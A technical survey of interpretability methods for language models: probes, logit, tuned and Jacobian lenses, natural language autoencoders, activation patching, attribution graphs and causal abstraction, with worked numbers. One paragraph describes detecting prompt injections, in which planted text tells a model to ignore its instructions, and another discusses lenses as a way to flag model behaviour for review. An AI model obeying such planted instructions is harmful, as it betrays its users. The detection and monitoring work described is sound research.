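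Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will recover an answer. States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting each state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

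### Borrowing the model's own output layer

Each probe covers a single property, which a researcher has to choose and label in advance. Vocabulary projection needs no labels, because it reuses the output layer of the language model:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

The matrix W_U has a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and norm rescales the state as the model does before its output layer. The model computes its next-token probabilities by applying this formula to the last state. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same formula to earlier states.

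That this works at all may seem surprising, since the model never sends a middle state to its output layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain it through the running sum inside a transformer. If F_j is what layer j adds, the last state is

h_final = h_k + F_{k+1} + F_{k+2} + …

The logit lens decodes h_k as if the later layers added nothing. If those layers mostly refine a prediction that is already in the sum, and keep it in the same format, h_k will point towards the right words. In GPT-2, the readouts did approach the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer.

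The logit lens worked less well on other models. Belrose and colleagues applied it to GPT-Neo-2.7B on a passage of text and got nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top readout in more than half the layers was often the latest input word, which is not a plausible prediction of the next one.

The logit lens can mislead even when its readouts look sensible. Averaged over a large sample of text, it gave some tokens far more probability than the final layer did. This bias was about 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final predictions of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differed by only 0.0068 bits. With a bias this large, a change in the readout from one layer to the next may come from the lens rather than from new evidence the model has processed.

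Belrose and colleagues give two causes for the problem. Later layers may add a similar amount to the state whatever the input, and the lens wrongly leaves this out. The way states encode information also changes from layer to layer, so a direction that stands for "dog" at layer 10 may stand for something else at layer 30.

### A translator for each layer

The tuned lens corrects for both. It gives every layer k a learned matrix A_k, which converts the state to the final layer's format, and a learned vector b_k, which stands in for the average of the missing additions:

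softmax(W_U norm(A_k h_k + b_k))

Belrose and colleagues train each of these translators to reproduce the model's own final probabilities, whether or not the model is right. They argue that this doesn't push the translator to learn facts that the model hasn't learned. A full set takes less than an hour to train on a machine with eight graphics processors.

Across models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. It also improved some measurements that depend on the readouts. One such measurement estimates an example's difficulty by the layer after which the top prediction stops changing. Belrose and colleagues correlated this layer with how late in training the model learned the example, and the correlation was higher with the tuned lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On one of those tasks, deciding whether two questions mean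 the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

The sequence of readouts can also be used to detect prompt injections, in which planted text tells a model to ignore its instructions. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one detector had an AUC of 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens. But a simpler method, which only measured how unusual a middle-layer state was, also scored 1.00, so detecting these injections doesn't require reading the state as words.

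Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens relied on the same parts of the state as the model. They searched for the directions that most affected the lens's output, erased each one from the model's state by setting it to its average value, and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. None of the directions they found had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

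A lens trained on correct answers instead of the model's own predictions may, like a probe, learn the facts itself rather than read them from the model. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained such lenses on models that had memorized invented biographies, using some of the people for training and others for testing. The lenses could read facts about new people if the model had memorized their biographies, but did worse than guessing if it had not, so the facts must have come from the model. They also warn that if a tuned lens reads more from a state than the plain output layer does, the gap doesn't measure information missing from the state, because both read the same state.

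### From the next word to words the model might say later

Training a lens to match the final prediction is an odd choice if the goal is to see the intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's study of its own Claude models, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer. On one prompt, the model had to think of "Mars" to reach the answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the layers onwards. The logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red", but produced fragments such as "vah" before the 58 per cent mark.

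In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from its constant b_k, which is the same for every input, so at those depths the lens mostly predicted typical output and made little use of the state.

Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens, which estimates how the state affects what the model might say, now or later. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If raising one number in a middle state by 0.1 raises a number in the final state by 0.3, the entry for that pair is 3. The lens uses an average of such tables:

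J_k = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_k,t, for all t′ ≥ t

lens(h_k) = softmax(W_U norm(J_k h_k))

Here t is the position of the state and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. A table from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to produce a word with the way it uses the state in that context. Averaging keeps mainly the general tendency. If J_k is the identity matrix, which leaves h_k unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

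On the Mars prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", it ranked 21 first at one depth, 42 somewhat later and 49 in the last few layers. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens found the steps most reliably of the three lenses, and the tuned lens least reliably. The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was worst. The tuned lens is therefore better for finding when the answer becomes predictable, and the Jacobian lens for finding what the model computed on the way.

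#### Swapping a spider for an ant

The Jacobian lens assigns every token a direction in the state, so researchers can also use it to edit. Consider the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then exchanged "spider" for "ant":

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

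V contains the directions for the two words, c measures how strongly the state points along each, and σ swaps the two strengths. If "spider" had a strength of 4 and "ant" a strength of 1, they would become 1 and 4, and the rest of the state would stay the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

In 50 similar two-step questions, swapping the intermediate word for a random one from the same category produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer did, which suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer. The swaps therefore probably don't work just because the "spider" direction includes some of the direction for "8".

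This is stronger evidence than a readout alone because it shows that later layers respond to the part of the state that the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues built ordinary probe directions for the intermediate concepts and split each into a part that the Jacobian lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they also held the first part at its original value.

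A word can be readable in a model's state without affecting the model's current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its state. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, although the lens had shown "Spanish" about as often in that task as in the others.

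This lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right column, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared once the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, so it had evidently represented the length all along in a format that the lens didn't pick up.

#### What the lens misses

The basic Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, which a person has to combine. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how these concepts relate to one another. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those states lack such concepts or the lens fails to detect them. They also can't make sense of some readouts from later layers.

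Swaps also fail fairly often. Exchanging one concept for another across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps involving numbers did badly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because its representation of them doesn't line up with the number tokens.

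Gurnee and colleagues suggest the Jacobian lens as a low-compute way to flag model behaviour for review, but they don't claim it would reveal every plan a model carries out. Vocabulary readouts can also show no intermediate steps even when a model reaches the right answer, as Lam-Muir (2026) found with a small recurrent model in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*. Most of the evidence for the Jacobian lens comes from Anthropic's proprietary models, whose states outsiders can't record. However, Gurnee and colleagues have released code for open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one.

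### Describing a state in sentences

More ambitious methods decode states into sentences. Some researchers patch a state into a prompt and have the model describe it, while others train a second model to answer questions about states. Both methods can express relationships that a list of words can't, but a fluent model may also generate a description that has little to do with the state. Gurnee and colleagues identify this as a particular risk of such methods.

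Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, have a check built into their training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes their two parts. A verbalizer receives a state z and writes a description. A reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original state, giving ẑ. The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the two match:

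reward = −2(1 − cos(z, ẑ))

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, so a perfect reconstruction scores 0. A reconstruction with a cosine of 0.9 scores −0.2, an unrelated vector at a right angle scores −2, and one pointing the opposite way scores −4. The verbalizer has to put information about the state into its description because the description is the reconstructor's only input.

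*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that training from copies of the target model alone was unstable, so both parts first learn from states paired with Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. This helps keep the descriptions in readable English, but it may also bias them towards the text's content and away from what the model was doing with that text.

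A high reward doesn't guarantee a true description. The reconstructor might recover the state from a few accurate phrases even if another phrase is false. Training the two parts together could also give a phrase a meaning that an outside reader wouldn't recognize. Researchers therefore need tests that don't depend on the reconstructor.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses one such test on a simpler reader, which ranks candidate phrases by how well they match a state. The test keeps the candidates fixed and substitutes a different state. If the ranking stays the same, the reader is responding to the phrases and not to the state. A second check tests whether the reader can reconstruct single-token concepts held out from its training.

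*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions of a model's states reveal something that the model doesn't report when asked. Its autoencoder describes states from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, one token position at a time. One test used English essays by native speakers of nine languages. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B for attributes such as the writer's native language, phrasing the question in 32 ways. They gave it either the text itself or only descriptions of four to eight states from random points in the text. For almost every phrasing, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

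Since the verbalizer never received the essays as input, the states must contain clues to these attributes. But the verbalizer started as a copy of Qwen3-8B, and it may have inferred things from those clues that the original model did not. Hewitt and Liang raised the same concern about probes with a thousand hidden units, and the verbalizer is much larger, with about 8 billion parameters.

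## The case for tracing components and causes: circuit analysis

Even a perfectly accurate description of a state would not show how the network produced it. If a reader finds "Texas" in a transformer's running sum, an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) might have copied it from earlier in the text, or a feed-forward network might have supplied it from information stored in its weights.

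Supporters of circuit analysis want an explanation that covers these steps. They identify the components that write to a state and those that read from it, then test each one by changing it and measuring the effect on the output. The Jacobian lens experiment that swapped a spider for an ant applied this kind of test to one concept. Circuit analysis extends the test to the chain of components between the prompt and the answer.

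### Activation patching

Activation patching compares three runs of the same network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher saves its internal activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a similar prompt with a different answer, "The Louvre is in".
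3. In the patched run, the model processes the Louvre prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as the output of one feed-forward network, with the saved one from the clean run. The later layers then compute with the replacement.

If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the saved activation carried information about the landmark that later components could use. The researcher repeats the third step for every component of interest.

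To measure how far the answer moves, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, use a recovery score:

recovery = 1 − KL_patched / KL_corrupted

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a run's next-token probabilities are from those of the clean run:

KL = Σ p_clean · ln(p_clean / p_run)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A recovery score of 1 therefore means the patch fully restored the clean output, 0 means it brought the output no closer, and a negative score means it made the match worse. For answers of several tokens, Aswal and colleagues average the divergence over the tokens before taking the ratio.

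The following probabilities are invented:

| Run | Rome | Paris | Other words | KL from clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.46 |
| Patched | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The recovery score is 1 − 0.12/1.46, or about 0.92, but other measures give different results for the same patch. The patch restores 0.50 of the 0.70 that "Rome" lost in probability, or 71 per cent. Measured by the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, it restores 67 per cent, and if only the top answer counts, the recovery is complete.

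Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures but trust the logit difference most. Each component adds to the running sum, so it contributes a roughly fixed amount to each word's score before softmax. Its effect on probability varies, since adding 2 to a word's score can raise the word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can mislead when a patch simply damages the model, because lowering the score for "Paris" can look like progress towards "Rome".

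Scores that divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs also become unreliable when that gap is small. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) avoids this by counting how often the patched model still ranks the right candidate above the wrong one.

#### What the comparison controls for

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components patching can find. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre picks out components that deal with the landmark. Translating the prompt into Italian would pick out those that represent the language. Changing "The Colosseum is in the city of" to "The Colosseum is in the country of" would pick out those that determine which fact the model recalls. Patching misses components that treat the original and corrupted prompts alike, even if the answer depends on them.

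Ablation, which replaces an activation with zeros or an average, is less specific than patching. If ablating a component makes the answer wrong, the component might have carried the landmark, the language or the fact that the sentence is about a location. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore usually prefer patching. They also note that patched activations tend to be less unusual for the model than ablated ones.

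Patching can still create states that the model would never reach by itself. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for interpretability, cites 2025 research that found some large patching effects to be spurious for this reason. The library flags a patch if the patched activation falls outside the component's usual range and the effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the runs.

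### From single patches to a circuit

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Researchers can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run, which tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda show the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the score for "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words.

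Corrupting the head, the neuron or either input word breaks the completion, so all of them are necessary. But restoring the neuron's output is sufficient, because it already reflects everything the earlier components did. Restoring only the head does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who tested only for sufficiency would find the neuron but miss the head.

The opposite happens if either of two components can do the job alone. Corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, so a test for necessity misses both. Restoring either one brings the behaviour back.

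To assemble a circuit, researchers usually begin by testing whole states at particular layers and positions, then narrow the search to attention heads and feed-forward networks, and sometimes to single neurons. These tests identify the parts but not the connections between them, so researchers also use path patching, which lets a patch affect only one chosen later component. In the Nobel example, restoring just the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron brings back "Prize".

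Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that ordinary patching does not. Component A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B takes A's output as input and adjusts the result. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

The final test is to corrupt everything outside the proposed circuit at once, across a wide range of prompts. If the behaviour persists, the circuit includes the components that the behaviour needs on those prompts. The circuit may still contain unnecessary parts, and the result doesn't extend to other kinds of prompts. Researchers have to decide how much of the behaviour a circuit should reproduce. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a circuit that achieves 80 per cent of the performance with 1 per cent of the components more impressive than one that achieves 90 per cent with 10 per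 cent.

### Attribution graphs

A circuit made of whole attention heads and feed-forward networks can be hard to interpret because each of these components does many unrelated jobs. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which break the computation on a single prompt into smaller parts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs in four steps.

Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's feed-forward networks. Its units, called features, are trained so that only a few are active at a time. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and all later ones. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on a typical token.

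Second, they substitute the transcoder for the feed-forward networks on one prompt. An error term makes up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from every other, as they were in the original run. With these fixed, the direct effect of feature s on feature t is a simple product:

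A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the first feature's activation, and w_{s→t} is the strength of its connection to the second. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2.0 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1.0 to that feature's input. The "say Austin" feature becomes active if the sum of the contributions from all sources passes a threshold.

Third, they prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by 20 per cent. Researchers then group related features by hand.

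Finally, researchers test the graph by suppressing or activating groups of features in the original model. The transcoder may compute the same output differently from the model, so the graph is only a hypothesis until it passes these tests.

#### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

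The graph contained a path through an intermediate result. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used both routes.

The researchers then tested the graph's predictions on the model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital and left the "Texas" features largely unchanged.

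For the swap, the researchers took "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt, and suppressed the "Texas" features. The model then answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because such places fit this circuit less naturally.

The suppression tests connect the intermediate result to the part of the prompt it came from and the part of the answer it affected. They also distinguish it from a parallel step, which recognized that the question asks for a capital.

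Attribution graphs can also show where a result is stored. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet that ended in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break before the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues changed these features, the last word was affected only if they made the change at that line break. Someone who read the state just before the final word would have missed the plan. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

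#### How closely the graphs match the model

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas and rhyming couplet examples are selected successes, so they show that a model can compute in this way but not how often it does.

Ameisen and colleagues ran the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model without error terms. It predicted the same next token as the original model in half of the cases, excluding easy tokens, on which the model was more than 80 per cent confident. They also compared the influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the graphs, with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72.

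Long chains are less reliable than this figure suggests, and less reliable than links between neighbouring steps. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the substitute, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers.

The type of transcoder can change how many steps a computation appears to take. In one analogy about capitals, separate transcoders for each layer showed "Copenhagen" features activating one another along a path of length seven. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but may hide steps that the model performs.

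*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a computation with several successive steps by a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results, which is a serious flaw for anyone trying to recover the stages of a computation. Common training penalties that keep the number of active features low encouraged this replacement.

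Frozen attention patterns leave another gap. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on the correct option, but did not show how the model recognized that 1945 was correct, because that step depended on attention.

Later work has begun to fill this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added explanations of attention patterns in terms of interacting features. The OpenMOSS research group built a version with interpretable attention components. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, uses this version to produce a new Dallas–Austin graph.

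#### The work of reading a graph

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes considerable computation, but researchers can reuse it for many prompts, and each graph is then quick to produce. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses transcoders on the Qwen-3 models, reports that producing a graph takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

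Interpreting the graph takes longer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a model that also processes images, but human experts still had to derive the final circuits. *ADAG* (2026) automates more of the process. It traces circuits through ordinary neurons, using the method that Arora and colleagues had found to work best, then groups the neurons and describes each group in words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to annotate the graph, but its grouping step ignores where each feature is active and how features influence each other.

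Labels are also easy to get wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but at first they thought it represented sums ending in 5. They discovered the mistake because they could check every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Researchers can't check every case for a feature like "harmful request".

### Causal abstraction

Researchers use attribution graphs to work from a network's components to a description of its algorithm. In causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted to neural networks, the researcher starts with a proposed algorithm and matches one of its variables to part of a stage state. The researcher then replaces that part with its value from another input and checks whether the network's answer changes as it would under the algorithm.

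Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that suits this method. The network receives four items and has to decide whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: both match, or neither does. One possible algorithm is

left = (x_1 equals x_2)

right = (x_3 equals x_4)

answer = (left equals right)

Suppose the first input is A, A, B, C. Its left pair matches and its right pair doesn't, so the answer is no. The second input is D, E, G, G, where only the right pair matches, so the answer is also no. If we replace the value of "left" in the first input with its value from the second, neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm predicts yes.

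The researcher makes the corresponding exchange in the network. If the network also answers yes, this is evidence that the exchanged part of its state plays the role of "left". Copying over the second input's answer could not explain the result, because neither input produces a yes by itself. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such exchanges for which the network gives the predicted answer.

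A variable rarely occupies a few neurons of its own, so researchers first convert the state to new coordinates with a reversible map φ. They exchange some of the new coordinates and convert the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the coordinates for "left" taken from the second input)

Distributed alignment search trains φ to make the exchanges succeed. Geiger and colleagues used linear maps that rotate the coordinate axes, possibly with a reflection.

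#### When the map does the work

Training φ raises the same concern as training a powerful probe. Sutter and colleagues proved that, without restrictions on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every state still identifies the input it came from and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some state that can produce it.

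The reason is that an extremely powerful map could compute the network's input from the state, run the hypothesised algorithm itself, and then produce a state that leads the network to the predicted answer. The exchange would succeed even if the network had never computed "left".

Flexible maps caused this problem in experiments too. On the matching-pairs task, they reached more than 80 per cent accuracy with an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues then used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". They proposed an algorithm that uses the order of the names, and flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random parameters, which could not do the task.

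The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. On the sentence task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's. The restricted test can distinguish a network that has learned the task from one that hasn't.

But a linear map may miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. In the network for matching pairs, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while flexible maps did almost perfectly at every layer. We can't tell from the linear result alone whether the third layer has discarded the variable or encodes it differently. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be.

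They also point out that their proof requires complete knowledge of the network and its states, so it doesn't guarantee that researchers could learn the perfect map from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs. This makes the proof less relevant in practice, although the maps in the experiments did succeed on held-out examples. Running controls is a more useful safeguard. Researchers have already adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction, and a match that also succeeds in an untrained network is poor evidence about the trained one.

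### Several explanations for one behaviour

Simple, strict tests can also accept more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Logic gates can compute this in many ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check separately for each of the two input combinations that make exclusive or true.

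The researchers found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543. They also started with two candidate algorithms and tested them by exchanging states. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different mappings.

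As the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had only one. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond four functions did not reduce it further.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies, including that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change the network's answer, but less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the network computed a particular intermediate result, because two equally successful explanations may differ on that point.

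Another reply is that tiny networks may be unrepresentative. Méloux and colleagues accept that this is possible but think that those who make this argument need to explain why the problem would disappear in larger networks. They also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Preferring the smallest circuit would eliminate some candidates, but in these experiments it still left more than one explanation. Stricter tests could help more. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out and to pass several different kinds of test. The Dallas experiments partly meet this standard, because they measured effects on intermediate features as well as on the final answer. Another option is to train networks to have sparse circuits from the start.

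### When other components compensate

Removing a component can also change what the others do. Given the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", certain attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe earlier work in which researchers ablated one of these heads and found that backup heads, normally inactive on this task, took over.

When a head is removed, its backups can make up for part of the lost effect, about 70 per cent in one cited measurement. If a head normally adds 2.0 to the lead of "Mary" over "John", its backups would restore 1.4 of that after its removal. The lead would fall by only 0.6, so the head would look much less important than it was.

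Heimersheim and Nanda reply that the remaining effect is usually large enough to notice. Researchers can also use path patching to change only the head's direct contribution to the output. The backups' inputs then stay the same, so they don't compensate. But an ordinary ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the component contributed nothing in the original run.

Heads that work against the right answer cause a different problem. A circuit that leaves out these heads and half of the helpful ones may match the model's full performance and so appear complete. KL divergence would penalize a circuit for doing better or worse than the model, but it would also count differences unrelated to the behaviour under study. Heimersheim and Nanda considered this problem unsolved in 2024.

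### The three approaches compared

Errors that cancel out can also make a patching experiment misleading. In the four-box example, correcting all four probabilities that the faulty find module passes to count would leave the answer at no. Changing only the cat's probability, from 0.90 to 0.05, would lower the sum to 2.00 and change the answer to yes, which shows that the network got the right answer because it had mistaken the cat for a dog.

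| | Stage-state reading | Probing | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A state whose format has a known meaning, or an output layer that can turn it into words | Recorded states and examples labelled with the chosen property | Access to the network's components, suitable pairs of inputs and a measure of the behaviour; attribution graphs may also need a transcoder |
| What it can show | What the state appears to represent on a particular input | Whether a chosen property can be predicted from the state | Which components affect the answer, and through which other components |
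| Typical error | Trusting a label that doesn't match what the numbers mean | Crediting the network with something the probe learned | Treating one of several possible explanations as the only one, or missing a component because others compensate |
| Cost | Low for each reading, but designing readable states can require special training and many labels | Labels and a short training run for each property | Many runs of the network and often much human interpretation; training a transcoder adds a large initial cost |
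| The faulty find module | The fault is visible at once: 0.10 for the brown dog and 0.90 for the cat | A probe given only these probabilities can't tell the cat from the black dog that also has 0.90; a probe that also receives image features might label every box correctly and hide the fault | Correcting all four probabilities has no effect on the answer; correcting only the cat's changes it and exposes the fault |

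## Does each module do the job its name says?

In the first papers on module networks, researchers checked the modules by looking at a few attention maps, and Hu and colleagues asked people how clear the steps were. In 2020, Subramanian and colleagues tested the modules more directly by comparing what each one produced with what it should have produced on hundreds of examples.

They built two networks. The first decides whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs, using examples from the NLVR2 dataset. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and the modules work on them as in the four-box example. The second network answers questions about passages from DROP, a dataset about football games and historical events. Its find module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage, so find[touchdown] should put all of it on the words that describe touchdowns.

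### Scoring a module

Module-wise faithfulness is how well each module performs its intended operation. To measure it, annotators marked the correct module outputs for 536 NLVR2 examples and 215 DROP questions. The researchers supplied the correct programs so that parsing mistakes would not count against the modules.

On images, a module selects a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. The selection is correct if the box matches one that an annotator drew, meaning that the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, recall is the share of annotated boxes that the module found, and the two combine into

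F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the four-box example, the faulty find module selected the cat and two of the three dogs. Its precision and recall are both 2/3, so its F1 is 0.67. The working module's F1 is 1.

On text, the score is a form of cross-entropy, and lower is better:

score = −Σ ln(probability on span i)

Here a span is a stretch of text that the module should select, and the sum covers all such spans. Suppose a passage describes two touchdowns. A module that puts a probability of 0.45 on each scores 1.60, while one that puts 0.89 on the first and 0.01 on the second scores 4.72. Even a perfect module would score 1.39, because it has to divide its probability between the two spans.

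### Right answers from the wrong boxes

The table shows the results on images. The count module is the flexible one or plain addition, both introduced earlier, or a compromise described below.

| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) | find | filter | relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Plain addition | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
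| Compromise count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Compromise count, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Compromise count, pre-trained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Compromise count, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Upper bound | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The network with the flexible count module was almost as accurate as LXMERT (71.7 per cent), the non-modular network it was built on, but its faithfulness was only 0.11. In one example, its find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet the count module still returned the correct number, three.

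The best combination of changes raised faithfulness to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. That faithfulness score is only about half of the possible maximum, which is 0.89 because the detector's boxes don't always match the annotators'.

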